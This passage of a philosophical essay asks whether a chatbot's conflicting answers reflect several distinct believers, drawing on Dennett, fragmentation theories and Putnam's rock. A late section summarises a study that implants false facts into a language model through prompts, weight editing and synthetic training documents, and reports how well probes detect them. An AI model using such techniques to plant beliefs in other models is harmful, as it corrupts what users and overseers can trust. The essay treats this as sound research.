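The last entry follows from counting messages. There are 2^1000 possible patterns of answers but only 2^210 messages of 210 bits, and each message describes one pattern. If a 210-bit message does describe the answers, chance is a very poor explanation. Both believer descriptions use the same two believers, so only the labels make one description uninformative and the other highly informative.

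A third believer adds 100 bits for its beliefs, and each label needs two bits instead of one, so the total rises to 320. With ten believers, one for each prompt, the beliefs alone take 1,000 bits, which is no fewer than listing the answers would take. The researcher doesn't need to set a maximum number of believers, because adding one that answers under only one prompt doesn't reduce the total.

The believers should be compared with the shortest description that has no believers in it. This can be much shorter than the plain list, because models give the same answer to many questions whatever the prompt. Suppose that 90 of the 100 answers never change and only 10 questions are contested. Two believers with free labels now take 300 bits: 200 for their beliefs, and 100 to say who answered each contested question under each prompt. That is 700 bits fewer than the plain list, but the believers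 don't account for any of the saving. A description without them takes 290 bits: 100 to mark which questions are contested, 90 to give each stable answer once, and 100 to list the contested answers. Two believers with one label per prompt take 210 bits, which saves 80 bits over that description, compared with 790 over the plain list.

### Compression and real patterns

Dennett, one of the philosophers behind interpretationism, made compression the test of whether a pattern is real. His example in *Real Patterns* (1991) is a set of black-and-white images, each made of 900 dots. A program printed the same row of black bars in all of them and then added different amounts of random noise. Transmitting any of these images dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the dots that depart from them takes fewer bits if the noise is light, but with enough noise the list grows so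 long that mentioning the bars no longer shortens the description. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

For Dennett, beliefs are real in the sense that attributing them lets us predict behaviour with much less work. He imagines a vast grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, arranged so that the grid works as a computer playing chess. One could predict what it does next by calculating the state of trillions of cells. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could look for a good move instead, and would usually be right with a tiny fraction of the work. By this criterion, two believers attributed to a language model would count as real if describing them made its answers easier to predict.

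He also anticipates a trick that resembles the free label, which is to give each image a name, such as "F", and transmit only the name. A general method needs a name for every possible image, and there are 2^900 of those, so the longest names take 900 bits. The names seem much shorter than that only if we count just the images at hand. A researcher who writes "the sceptical believer answered this one" beside each awkward answer is doing something similar, unless she also counts the length of the labels.

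Dennett allows that more than one sorting may be best. He describes two observers, Jones and Brown, who interpret the same person differently and bet on what she will do. Each treats some of her behaviour as meaningful and the rest as noise, but they disagree about which is which. Both may do better than chance, with neither winning consistently when their predictions differ. Dennett concludes that there could then be two equally real patterns and no further fact about which set of beliefs she has. A defender of many believers who adopts his criterion should accept that two rival sets of believers could predict a model's answers equally well.

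McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that compression cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones. How well a pattern compresses some data depends on the noise, which may have nothing to do with the pattern. Even when a real cause produces a pattern, changing the other causes at work can add so much noise that a spurious pattern gives a shorter description of the data. McAllister also argues that every pattern in a set of data is evidence of some structure in the world. If that were so, every sorting of a model's answers would reflect something real, and the charge of triviality would return.

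The bit counts show that he is right about noise. Suppose the two believers produce all the answers in the example, one label per prompt, but a random 25 per cent of the answers come out reversed. Describing the 250 exceptions takes about 800 bits. Adding the 210 bits for the believers makes the total slightly longer than the plain list, so by Dennett's criterion the pattern is not there, even though the believers generated the data. With 5 per cent noise the total is about 500 bits, well below the plain list, so the pattern is there by the same criterion.

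But the researcher can collect more data. If she uses 100 prompts instead of 10 and the noise stays at 25 per cent, the plain list takes 10,000 bits and the two-believer description takes about 8,400. The beliefs take 200 bits however many prompts she uses, while the number of bits saved keeps growing. So a failure to compress a small set of answers is weak evidence against two believers. McAllister's wider conclusion threatens the hypothesis less than it might seem to, because the researcher only has to find out whether two believers describe the answers better than the alternatives do, and whether they still do as new answers come in. She can do this without dividing all patterns into real and bogus.

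Millhouse (2021) revises Dennett's criterion by asking how difficult it is to interpret a system as having a given pattern. He argues that when the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. Here, the interpretation assigns each answer to a believer. The program is short if it only has to look up each prompt's label, but long if it has to decide separately for each of a thousand answers.

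### Two that are arbitrary and forty that are not

A short description with only two believers can still be a bad account of what a model believes. Suppose that five of the ten prompts tell the model to answer "yes" to everything and the other five tell it to answer "no". Two believers, with a label assigning each prompt to one of them, fit the answers perfectly. The first believes that the Earth moves, that species change and that a vacuum can exist, and the second denies all three. Both sets of beliefs are consistent, but nobody would conclude that the model contains two thinkers with these opinions, because it is following instructions that ignore what the questions are about.

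A simple rule for choosing can also take many preference orderings to describe. Kalai and colleagues consider a person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps out of politeness. She has one ranking of the slices and one rule, but with 16 slices it takes four orderings to explain her choices as picking the best. A voter who places 100 candidates on a line from left to right and always chooses the middle one of those standing needs more than forty orderings. Neither case gives any reason to suspect more than one chooser. The count is high because the method assumes that whoever is choosing always picks a favourite.

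In other cases a large number of believers is correct. Suppose a researcher asks the same 100 yes-or-no questions under each of 4,000 prompts. Each prompt asks the model to answer as one of forty historical figures, with 100 prompts per figure, and each figure's answers are always the same. A plain list of the answers takes 400,000 bits. Forty sets of beliefs take 4,000 bits, and labelling each prompt with one of the forty believers takes six bits, or 24,000 in all. The total is 28,000 bits, 7 per cent of the list. Allowing only two believers would make the description longer, because most of the figures would then appear as long lists of exceptions. The number of figures is therefore no reason to deny that they are believers, though whether they are believers or only parts that the model plays is a separate question.

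Kalai and colleagues admit that counting orderings is crude. They say the two-ordering account of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to state when each ordering applies. One applies when frog's legs are on the menu, and the other when they are not. The forty figures have the same advantage. If each prompt names its figure, the researcher's colleague can read the labels off the prompts, so the researcher does not need to send the 24,000 bits.

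## Second constraint: tie each believer to a stable prompt condition

If each prompt names its historical figure, the researcher knows which believer should answer before she sees the answer. The constraint requires this, so a believer counts only if the researcher can say in advance under what circumstances it answers. Philosophers developed a similar idea to make sense of people whose beliefs contradict one another.

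### Several maps in one mind

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis reported that he had once believed that the railway tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. A person's beliefs are often modeled as a single map by which she steers, but these three don't fit on one map. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines how someone with these beliefs might behave. If you ask him on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he takes the street and the tracks to be parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

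Egan objects that this man doesn't behave like someone with a single, inconsistent set of beliefs. He never gives up, picks directions at random or reads up on exotic geometries. In some places he acts as if Princeton had one possible layout, and elsewhere as if it had another. So Egan gives him two consistent maps. The map he uses on Nassau Street shows the street and the tracks both running east–west, while the one he uses on the train shows them both running north–south. Lewis called such a body of beliefs fragmented: "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." The fragments overlap, since both maps show the street and the tracks as parallel.

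We cannot predict what he will do from the two maps alone. A man who swapped them, using the east–west map on the train, would have the same maps but point in different directions. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the same point about a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. If we say only that each witness believes the culprit had a beard and also believes he had none, we miss the difference between them. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person with an access table. Each row lists an elicitation condition, which is a situation where she has to choose or answer, and the information available to her there. We can predict what she will do from the table and her desires.

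Some of their cases involve no contradiction. Jack can say at once that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he cannot produce the name. Similarly, a telephone book makes it easy to look up a number by name but very hard to look up a name by number. Such cases give us a reason to index beliefs to conditions even when there is no inconsistency to remove, and we have no such reason for a free partition.

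Fragmentation shows how to say when each set of beliefs is in use, but the sets can all belong to one believer, as Lewis's did on and off the train. Anyone who wants to call the sets separate believers needs a further argument.

### Norby's charge of triviality

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that this way of talking explains nothing. A fragmentationist would need a law connecting belief with behaviour: if you believe something, and the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to reason and act as if it is true. The only meaning Norby can find for "active" here is that the fragment's beliefs are guiding your behaviour. But being guided by beliefs partly consists in being disposed to act as if they are true. The law then amounts to saying that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true. A researcher who says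 that Aristotle is "in charge" whenever a model gives Aristotelian answers makes the same mistake.

A fragmentationist can avoid the triviality by stating the conditions, such as being on the train. Norby replies that fragments then add nothing to the conditions, because if we could learn from research on memory when each belief guides behaviour, we could predict behaviour without mentioning fragments. He also doubts that the mind has boundaries between the beliefs that are in use and the rest. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses while her beliefs about spiders stay dormant, although she probably stores both in the same memory system. If each belief has its own cues, no fixed grouping of beliefs will separate those in use from the others.

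Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, doubts that this is fatal, because fragmentationists could use research on memory to specify when a fragment is active. That answers the triviality objection, but Norby also complains that fragments would then be superfluous. Whether they would be depends on whether beliefs change together. Suppose that boarding the train changes what Lewis believes about the street, the station and the way to Canada all at once. Then one condition predicts many beliefs, and hearing one of them tells us which others to expect. If each belief instead responds to its own cues, a list of beliefs and their cues is a complete description, and the word "fragment" adds nothing. Norby's octopus example suggests that human memory often works in this second way. Language models might be different, which experiments can test.

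They also make it easier to define "active". A researcher can inspect a prompt she wrote more exactly than anyone can inspect the circumstances that make a person recall something. She can stipulate that Aristotle is active whenever the system prompt names him. The claim that the model will then answer as if the Earth stands still is no longer trivial, because the model may answer otherwise.

### Conversations as believers

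Two accounts of what believes things in a chatbot lead to conditions of this kind. One is Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's "What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide" (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, they work from interpretationism and require predictions of behaviour to be accurate, powerful and tractable. They reject the model as a whole as the believer because no one set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour adequately across contexts. Positing a separate believer for each answer would give perfect accuracy but no power, because a believer that exists for only one answer can't be used to predict anything else, so they want to avoid dividing the system too finely.

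Chalmers asks what we are talking to when we talk to a language model, and sets aside whether it really believes anything. He speaks instead of quasi-beliefs: something quasi-believes that the Earth moves if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer that the Earth moves. (Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.) Something must still have the quasi-beliefs, and Beckmann and Butlin list what Chalmers looks for in it. It should be what actually processes the user's messages and produces the replies, last through the conversation, and form a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones the theory attributes to it.

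The abstract model is not very coherent, because its behavior varies so much between contexts. Chalmers adds that a model does not change during a conversation, whereas whatever we are talking to seems to. The hardware is no better a candidate, because the service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on many people's conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual instance to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart that a customer can rely on. However, a virtual instance is tied to one model, and some services switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a sequence of instances in which each takes over the conversation's context from the one before.

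The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts about distributed processing. He argues that the appearance of a lasting mind behind a chatbot's character is an illusion. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that such characters could have minds.

Assigning answers to believers by thread has the great merit that a thread can turn out to contradict itself. This is possible because an answer's history determines which thread it belongs to, as with the branches in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

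But experimenters often put each question to a model in a fresh conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next. A thousand questions then produce a thousand threads, each almost certain to be consistent because it contains a single answer. If each thread is a separate believer, as on Chalmers's count, every answer gets its own believer. This is the trivial sorting again, although it now follows from a respectable theory instead of a researcher's convenience. The theory may be correct, but it predicts nothing about the next conversation unless threads of some kind resemble one another, for instance all those that begin with the same system prompt. A researcher who accepts Chalmers's count therefore still needs the prompt condition to say anything testable about the believers.

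### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a case where we know the right sorting because the experimenter built it into the data. It describes an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists statements that this author believes.

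Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict how each article continues without information about who wrote it. Of the new articles he sampled from the network, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and the other 36 per cent only with an O author. The articles contradicted one another, but most of them fitted an author with a single point of view.

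The network had also come to represent the type of author. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. This may be close to the highest accuracy possible. Suppose each statement is one token, and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. Then one O author in sixteen will have taken all five statements from the same set, and will look just like an A or a B author. Since a third of authors are type O, about 2 per cent of articles are misleading in this way. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89 per cent of the time.

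He concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with beliefs about its toy world, though one can easily make it act like an A author. He adds that when people with incompatible beliefs have written a model's training text, we should not expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve any given statement, because the beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in context. The experiment is very simple compared with a chatbot. The network was older in type and much smaller, and the authors in its training data recited facts for no purpose.

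If a researcher pooled all the network's statements and sorted them by consistency, she could put the A statements in one group and the B statements in another, and report two consistent believers. She would miss the third kind of author, the O authors, who are inconsistent. To find them, she has to keep the articles whole and notice that over a third of the articles mix A and B statements. Fixing the groups in advance therefore lets her discover an inconsistent believer, which sorting by consistency can never do. It also means that the many-believers hypothesis, which claims that every believer is consistent, can turn out to be false, as it does for this encyclopedia's authors.

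### Predicting the answers held back

In Andreas's set-up, nothing outside the article reveals its author, so one has to infer the author from the opening statements. Using those same statements as evidence that the author exists would be circular. To avoid this, one can infer the author from the first five statements and check the inference against the last five.

A researcher can do something similar with a chatbot. Suppose she has twenty yes/no questions on which Aristotle and a modern believer should disagree, and has written down how each would answer. She also has prompts that name nobody, such as passages of autobiography or letters in an old-fashioned style. Under each prompt, she asks ten of the questions, each in a new conversation, and assigns the prompt to whichever believer better matches the answers. She then predicts that the model will give that believer's answers to the other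 ten. If the model's answers were random, with yes and no equally likely, all ten predictions would be right on average once in 2^10, or 1,024, tries.

That figure holds only if she chooses the prompt and its believer before seeing the held-back answers. If she chooses between the two believers afterwards, a coin has a 1 in 512 chance of matching one of them perfectly. If she tests forty prompts and reports only the best, there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one will match its assigned believer perfectly by luck.

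Requiring ten out of ten is also harsh, since a believer that gave its own answer nine times out of ten would usually fail. A lower pass mark would fail fewer such believers, but the coin would also pass more often.

| Correct predictions needed | Chance that a coin passes | Chance that a 90 per cent reliable believer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| at least 9 | 1.1% | 74% |
| at least 8 | 5.5% | 93% |

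A few more prompts make up for a lower pass mark. If she requires eight correct predictions under each of five prompts, the reliable believer passes all five about 70 per cent of the time, while the coin does so about once in two million tries.

Besides the coin, she should worry about a model that says yes to everything, which would do well if Aristotle's answers happened to be mostly yes. She should therefore choose questions on which each believer says yes half the time. A more serious risk is that the held-back questions repeat the others in different words. If she assigns a prompt to Aristotle because the model denied that the Earth moves, predicting that it will affirm that the Earth is at rest is trivial. She would do better to assign prompts using astronomy and make her predictions about biology and medicine. Success would then show that beliefs on a range of subjects change together,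 which Norby's octopus gave us reason to doubt in people. If a prompt instead produced an Aristotelian in astronomy who holds modern views on medicine, that would count against her two believers.

### Role, wording and repetition

Even when a prompt condition predicts something, she should check how much of the variation in the answers it accounts for. She can ask the same question in two roles and two wordings, repeat each combination many times, and record every yes as 1 and every no as 0. The total variance is then exactly the sum of the variance between roles, between wordings within a role, and between repetitions of an identical prompt.

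Suppose two questions give these percentages of yes:

| | Assistant, wording 1 | Assistant, wording 2 | Aristotle, wording 1 | Aristotle, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question X | 95% | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Question Y | 95% | 15% | 85% | 5% |

Both questions have an average of 50 per cent and a total variance of 0.25. On question X, the two roles average 90 and 10 per cent. Each is 0.4 away from the overall average, so the roles contribute 0.4², or 0.16, which is 64 per cent of the total variance. The wordings contribute 1 per cent and repetition the remaining 35. On question Y, the roles contribute 1 per cent, the wordings 64 and repetition 35. If a researcher had put question Y to the assistant only in the first wording and to Aristotle only in the second, she would have found 95 per cent against 5, and she might have attributed the difference to the roles when nearly all of it came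 from the wording.

No prompt condition can account for the 35 per cent, because the prompts were identical and the answers still differed. A defender might say that the differing answers come from a single believer who is unsure. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives each condition its own degrees of belief, so its framework can describe someone who is confident in one situation and doubtful in another. But the percentages are only a rough guide to such doubt, since they also depend on the sampling settings.

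### Conditions as fine as the answers

Question Y suggests an objection. If dividing by role fails, the researcher can have one believer for each wording. Since any two different prompts differ somewhere in their text, once she has seen the answers she can always find a rule, perhaps about commas or the number of letters, that separates the prompts answered yes from those answered no. Such a rule seems to qualify as a prompt condition because one can check it without looking at the answers. But she used the answers to choose it, so she can still sort them as freely as before, except that she can't separate answers to identical prompts.

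Elga and Rayo acknowledge this danger for people. If the elicitation conditions are too specific, an access table may become "a mere listing of overly specific dispositions". They want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them in a reasonably systematic way. They do not require the rows to match parts of the brain, so that they can say that two creatures with very different insides have the same information available in the same situation. Egan's requirement is more basic. There must be some pattern of behaviour that would make it inappropriate to interpret a subject as acting on beliefs and desires.

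"Reasonably systematic" is vague, but testing conditions on new prompts makes it somewhat more precise. A condition that covers only one prompt predicts nothing about any other. A rule about commas covers new prompts, but if she chose it only because it fitted the old ones, there is no reason to expect it to do better than the coin. Conditions that are too broad also fail, because they group prompts that produce different answers. The useful level of detail is the one that best predicts answers to prompts that weren't used to choose it.

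This constraint may not fix the number of believers. Elga and Rayo allow for realists, who think there is a fact about which table represents someone's state of mind, and for others who may treat a table as a model and judge it by how fruitful it is. If tables are models, two researchers with different purposes could define the prompt conditions differently and count different numbers of believers without either being wrong. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict a chatbot's answers, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how many beings she might be harming.

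Sometimes a whole prompt is too coarse to pick out a single believer. Egan borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a man plays expert chess while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their games. He uses two bodies of belief at the same time, one for moving pieces and one for talking. Text from a language model can also express two sets of beliefs at once. Andreas gave a model a story about Pat, who has never seen a bowling ball and a leaf dropped together in a vacuum chamber and is now watching it happen. The model wrote that Pat predicts the ball will land first, then added that this is incorrect. Pat and the narrator disagree within one reply to one prompt, so a researcher who wants to treat both as believers has to assign parts of the reply to each, using rules such as "whatever the story reports as Pat's prediction belongs to Pat".

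Johnston raises a harder problem for such rules. She considers a smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit. Judging by her record, the smoker believes that she will smoke again. As the person who has to carry out the resolution, she also believes that she won't. Johnston thinks that if a friend offers the smoker a costly bet on whether she can last a year, she should weigh both of these contradictory beliefs. If Johnston is right, a single decision can draw on two fragments, and it would be a mistake to assign it to either one alone. The narrator's correction of Pat is somewhat similar, since it depends both on what Pat expects and on what actually happens in a vacuum.

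### When the prompt dictates the answer

Suppose the system prompt tells the model to maintain that the Earth stands still. The researcher can state this condition in advance, and it may predict the answer every time, but this shows only that the model follows instructions. People, too, can say what they were asked to say without believing it.

Norby makes the corresponding point about people with an example from Stalnaker. You tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were, so as not to hold up the conversation. Stalnaker calls this acceptance. I behave as though the tooth is gold for as long as the conversation lasts, just as a fragmented believer behaves as though her belief is true while its fragment is active. Norby concludes that if belief requires only that someone act on it in some circumstances, we cannot tell it apart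 from acceptance. On the traditional view we can, because people act on their beliefs in a wide range of circumstances.

A defender can exclude prompts that contain the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues used first-person questions and answers about a figure's life. If a model given only such facts about Aristotle then denies that a vacuum can exist, the prompt did not dictate the denial. The held-back questions serve the same purpose. But a well-read performer could pass both tests.

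Narrowing a condition often makes the answers easier to predict, but it also makes the supposed belief look more like acceptance, which is limited to a particular context and purpose. A defender who wants believers and not just predictable answers should therefore prefer broad conditions, such as an entire conversation in which the user asks for calculations and practical advice as well as opinions. Suppose that a model in the role of Aristotle defends Aristotelian physics, and the user then asks it where a stone lands if a sailor drops it from the mast of a moving ship. Many of Aristotle's followers expected it to land behind the mast. If the model calculates that the stone lands at the foot of the mast, as a modern physicist would, it seems only to have accepted the old physics for the sake of discussion. If it puts the stone behind the mast, it is using the old physics for more than stating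 opinions, though a performer who knew the subject could do the same until it had a reason to drop the part.

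## Third constraint: believers must hold up when circumstances change

A researcher can't tell a skilled performer from a believer using only the questions she first asked. The third constraint generalizes this point by requiring that a group of answers belong to one believer only if the answers would persist or change together in cases nobody has observed yet. Philosophers reached a similar requirement while arguing about whether a rock can run a program.

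### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which). If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the basis of a theory of mind. Chalmers sets out the argument and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

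We can match a rock's physical conditions between 12:00 and 12:07 to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same condition twice. We can call the conditions it passes through in the first minute *s*1, those in the second minute *s*2, and so on up to *s*7. If we define A as "*s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7" and B as "*s*2, *s*4 or *s*6", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton should. Grouping the conditions differently would make the rock match any other automaton that takes no input.

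A researcher who can partition a model's answers freely groups them to make them consistent, much as Putnam grouped the rock's conditions after the fact to fit the automaton.

Chalmers replies that a rule such as "A is followed by B" means that if the system were in A, however it got there, it would go into B. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither group. An automaton also usually has rules for states that don't come up on a particular run, such as "C is followed by D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to these rules. Putnam has matched only the sequence of states on one run, which Chalmers calls a trace, and a transcript is also a trace.

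### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own reply is too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the dial gives the rock extra conditions to which we can assign the unused states. If C never came up while the dial was at 1, we can assign C to a condition the rock would have been in with the dial at 2. All the claims about what would have happened are now true, so the rock again implements every automaton that takes no input.

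Automata that take input are harder to implement trivially, because they have to respond differently to different inputs. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that laboriously checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. With a dial and an input record added, the first machine counts as implementing the second.

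Chalmers requires each state to be a list of components, each located in its own part of the system and able to vary independently. Rules specify how each component's next value depends on the others, and the system must follow them for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. A fake can do this only by copying the whole previous state into every component. With three components, it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as large. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could be a fake of this kind, though he thinks his definition needs a further condition to exclude imaginary ones too.

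The researcher faces a similar difficulty. Suppose a model gives ten answers as an assistant and the ten opposite answers as Aristotle, and always repeats them. All 512 ways of dividing the answers between two believers pass a test of repetition. A hybrid with the assistant's opinions on five questions and Aristotle's on the other five is steady because each of its ten opinions is steady. As with the clock and the dial, the reliability comes from unrelated parts. To tell the hybrid from Aristotle, she has to find out whether changing one opinion changes others.

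Not everyone accepts that unrealised possibilities matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's, that blocking an idle connection in your brain would change what you would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to see how it could change your experience now. This problem is serious for theories of consciousness but less so for belief, because we attribute beliefs largely to predict what someone would do in circumstances that may or may not arise.

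Chalmers's stricter requirement still allows one system to have several minds. He expects that a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs at once would have two minds. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata simultaneously. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds, and Shagrir counts this against the idea that implementation is enough. Chalmers's requirement somewhat helps a defender of many believers, since her hypothesis is compatible with a standard that excludes the rock.

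### Four tests

With a language model, the researcher can often create the circumstances that did not occur the first time. She can reword the question, or challenge an answer and see whether the model defends it. She can set a task in which the belief matters but is not mentioned, and see whether the model relies on it. To test joint revision, she can present evidence against one belief and see whether the beliefs that rest on it change too.

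Defence and rewording test one belief at a time, so the hybrid would pass them whenever the assistant and Aristotle do. A task tests how beliefs are grouped only if it requires several of them at once. Joint revision always does, so it is the most useful of the four tasks for choosing between rival sortings.

Rewording a question must not change the prompt condition. A question in seventeenth-century English may bring out a different character, and then a new answer would not show that the old believer was unstable. The challenges also need care, because a believer should resist mere pressure, such as "Are you sure?", but give way to a good argument. Changing its mind may be a sign of intelligence if the questioner cites a well-conducted experiment.

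### Telling Aristotle about the ship

Suppose a model in the role of Aristotle is 90 per cent confident that a turning Earth would leave a falling stone behind. This premise is one of his reasons for thinking that the Earth is at rest. He thinks the Earth is 95 per cent likely to be at rest if the premise is true, and 45 per cent likely if it is false. His overall confidence that the Earth is at rest is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

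The researcher now tells him that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. Suppose this reduces his confidence in the premise to 20 per cent and affects his view of the Earth's motion only through the premise. His confidence that the Earth is at rest should fall to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. His belief that a vacuum cannot exist does not depend on the premise, so it should not change. In a separate conversation, she gives the assistant the same news, which it finds unsurprising.

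| Claim | Aristotle before | Aristotle after | Assistant before | Assistant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A turning Earth would leave a falling stone behind | 90% | 20% | 2% | under 1% |
| The Earth stands still | 90% | 55% | 1% | 1% |
| A vacuum cannot exist | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

A rival sorting could give Aristotle's premise about the stone to one believer and his opinion about the Earth to another, who shares the assistant's view of falling stones. Both believers are consistent, but the second never relied on the premise, so the news about the ship gives it no reason to change its mind about the Earth. If the model's confidence in that answer falls from 90 to 55 per cent, the rival sorting's prediction was wrong. If the model's confidence in all three of Aristotle's opinions falls together, however, it may just be ceasing to play Aristotle.

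If a researcher gave new evidence only to Aristotle, it would mean nothing that the assistant's opinions stayed the same. A conversation does not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so what a user says in one conversation normally cannot affect another. The researcher has to either give both believers the evidence or change the weights, which they share.

A believer can also respond reasonably in more than one way. Aristotle might accept the result but argue that a ship is too unlike the Earth for it to matter. Before presenting the evidence, the researcher should therefore establish which of his beliefs depend on which others, by asking him why he thinks the Earth is at rest and whether anything would change his mind. If she decides afterwards which beliefs are connected, she can make almost any pattern of changes look like joint revision.

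### Implanting false facts

The most thorough experiments on how firmly a model holds a belief tested newly implanted beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They studied "belief depth", which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

They first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. It covered some of the consequences that the bare fact leaves open, such as whether the year would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Then they tried three ways of implanting the fact. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written. The second, called mechanistic editing, alters the weights that connect a subject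 with the information the model stores about it. The third was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the fact as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not keep bringing the fact up.

To test whether the model used the false fact, the researchers gave it tasks that never mentioned the fact. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test whether the model would defend the fact, they told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it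 to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous answers did not count.

Models given system prompts did well on the tasks but often gave up the fact under pressure. Mechanistic editing did poorly on nearly everything. The synthetic documents produced beliefs that the models used and defended, unless the fact was too absurd. Some of these models tried to convert their opponent in the debate by citing details from the invented world.

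The researchers also tested the models with truth probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most facts implanted by prompts or by documents as true. The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a more demanding probe on it, searching for any single direction in the activations that would distinguish the false facts from the true ones.

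| Kind of falsehood | Example | With synthetic documents | Demanding probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Exposed |
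| Flagrant error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Brittle | Exposed |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because the unedited model already found many of those falsehoods plausible. Nor does the probe flagging a statement as false prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues point out that the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that wording.

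The documents were all in English, but the models trained on them gave the false answer about as often when the questions were reworded by translating them into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Longer reasoning also made little difference. When a different model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned longer about an implanted fact, it changed sides in 10 per cent of cases or fewer.

A model can also learn to state a fact without learning to use it. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse when it had to work out implications. A researcher who relied on direct questions would have missed this difference.

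The inverse-cube law is the most interesting case for the many-believers hypothesis. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, the model could identify it as false. To support the claim that there are two believers, one who solves problems and one who criticises texts, a researcher would have to show that the model's other opinions also change when it switches from solving problems to criticising passages. Otherwise "the critic" is just a name for the circumstances in which one answer changes.

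Slocum and colleagues came close to testing joint revision. Their questions about bakery safety and maintenance show that a new belief can change others that depend on it. But after arguing against a fact, they asked only about that fact. If they had asked again about the bakery's budget, they could have seen whether a model that gave up its belief about hot ovens also gave up the costs it had derived from it. They mention as a limitation that they studied isolated facts and not larger systems of belief, and a believer would need such a system.

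### Four ways to be Voldemort

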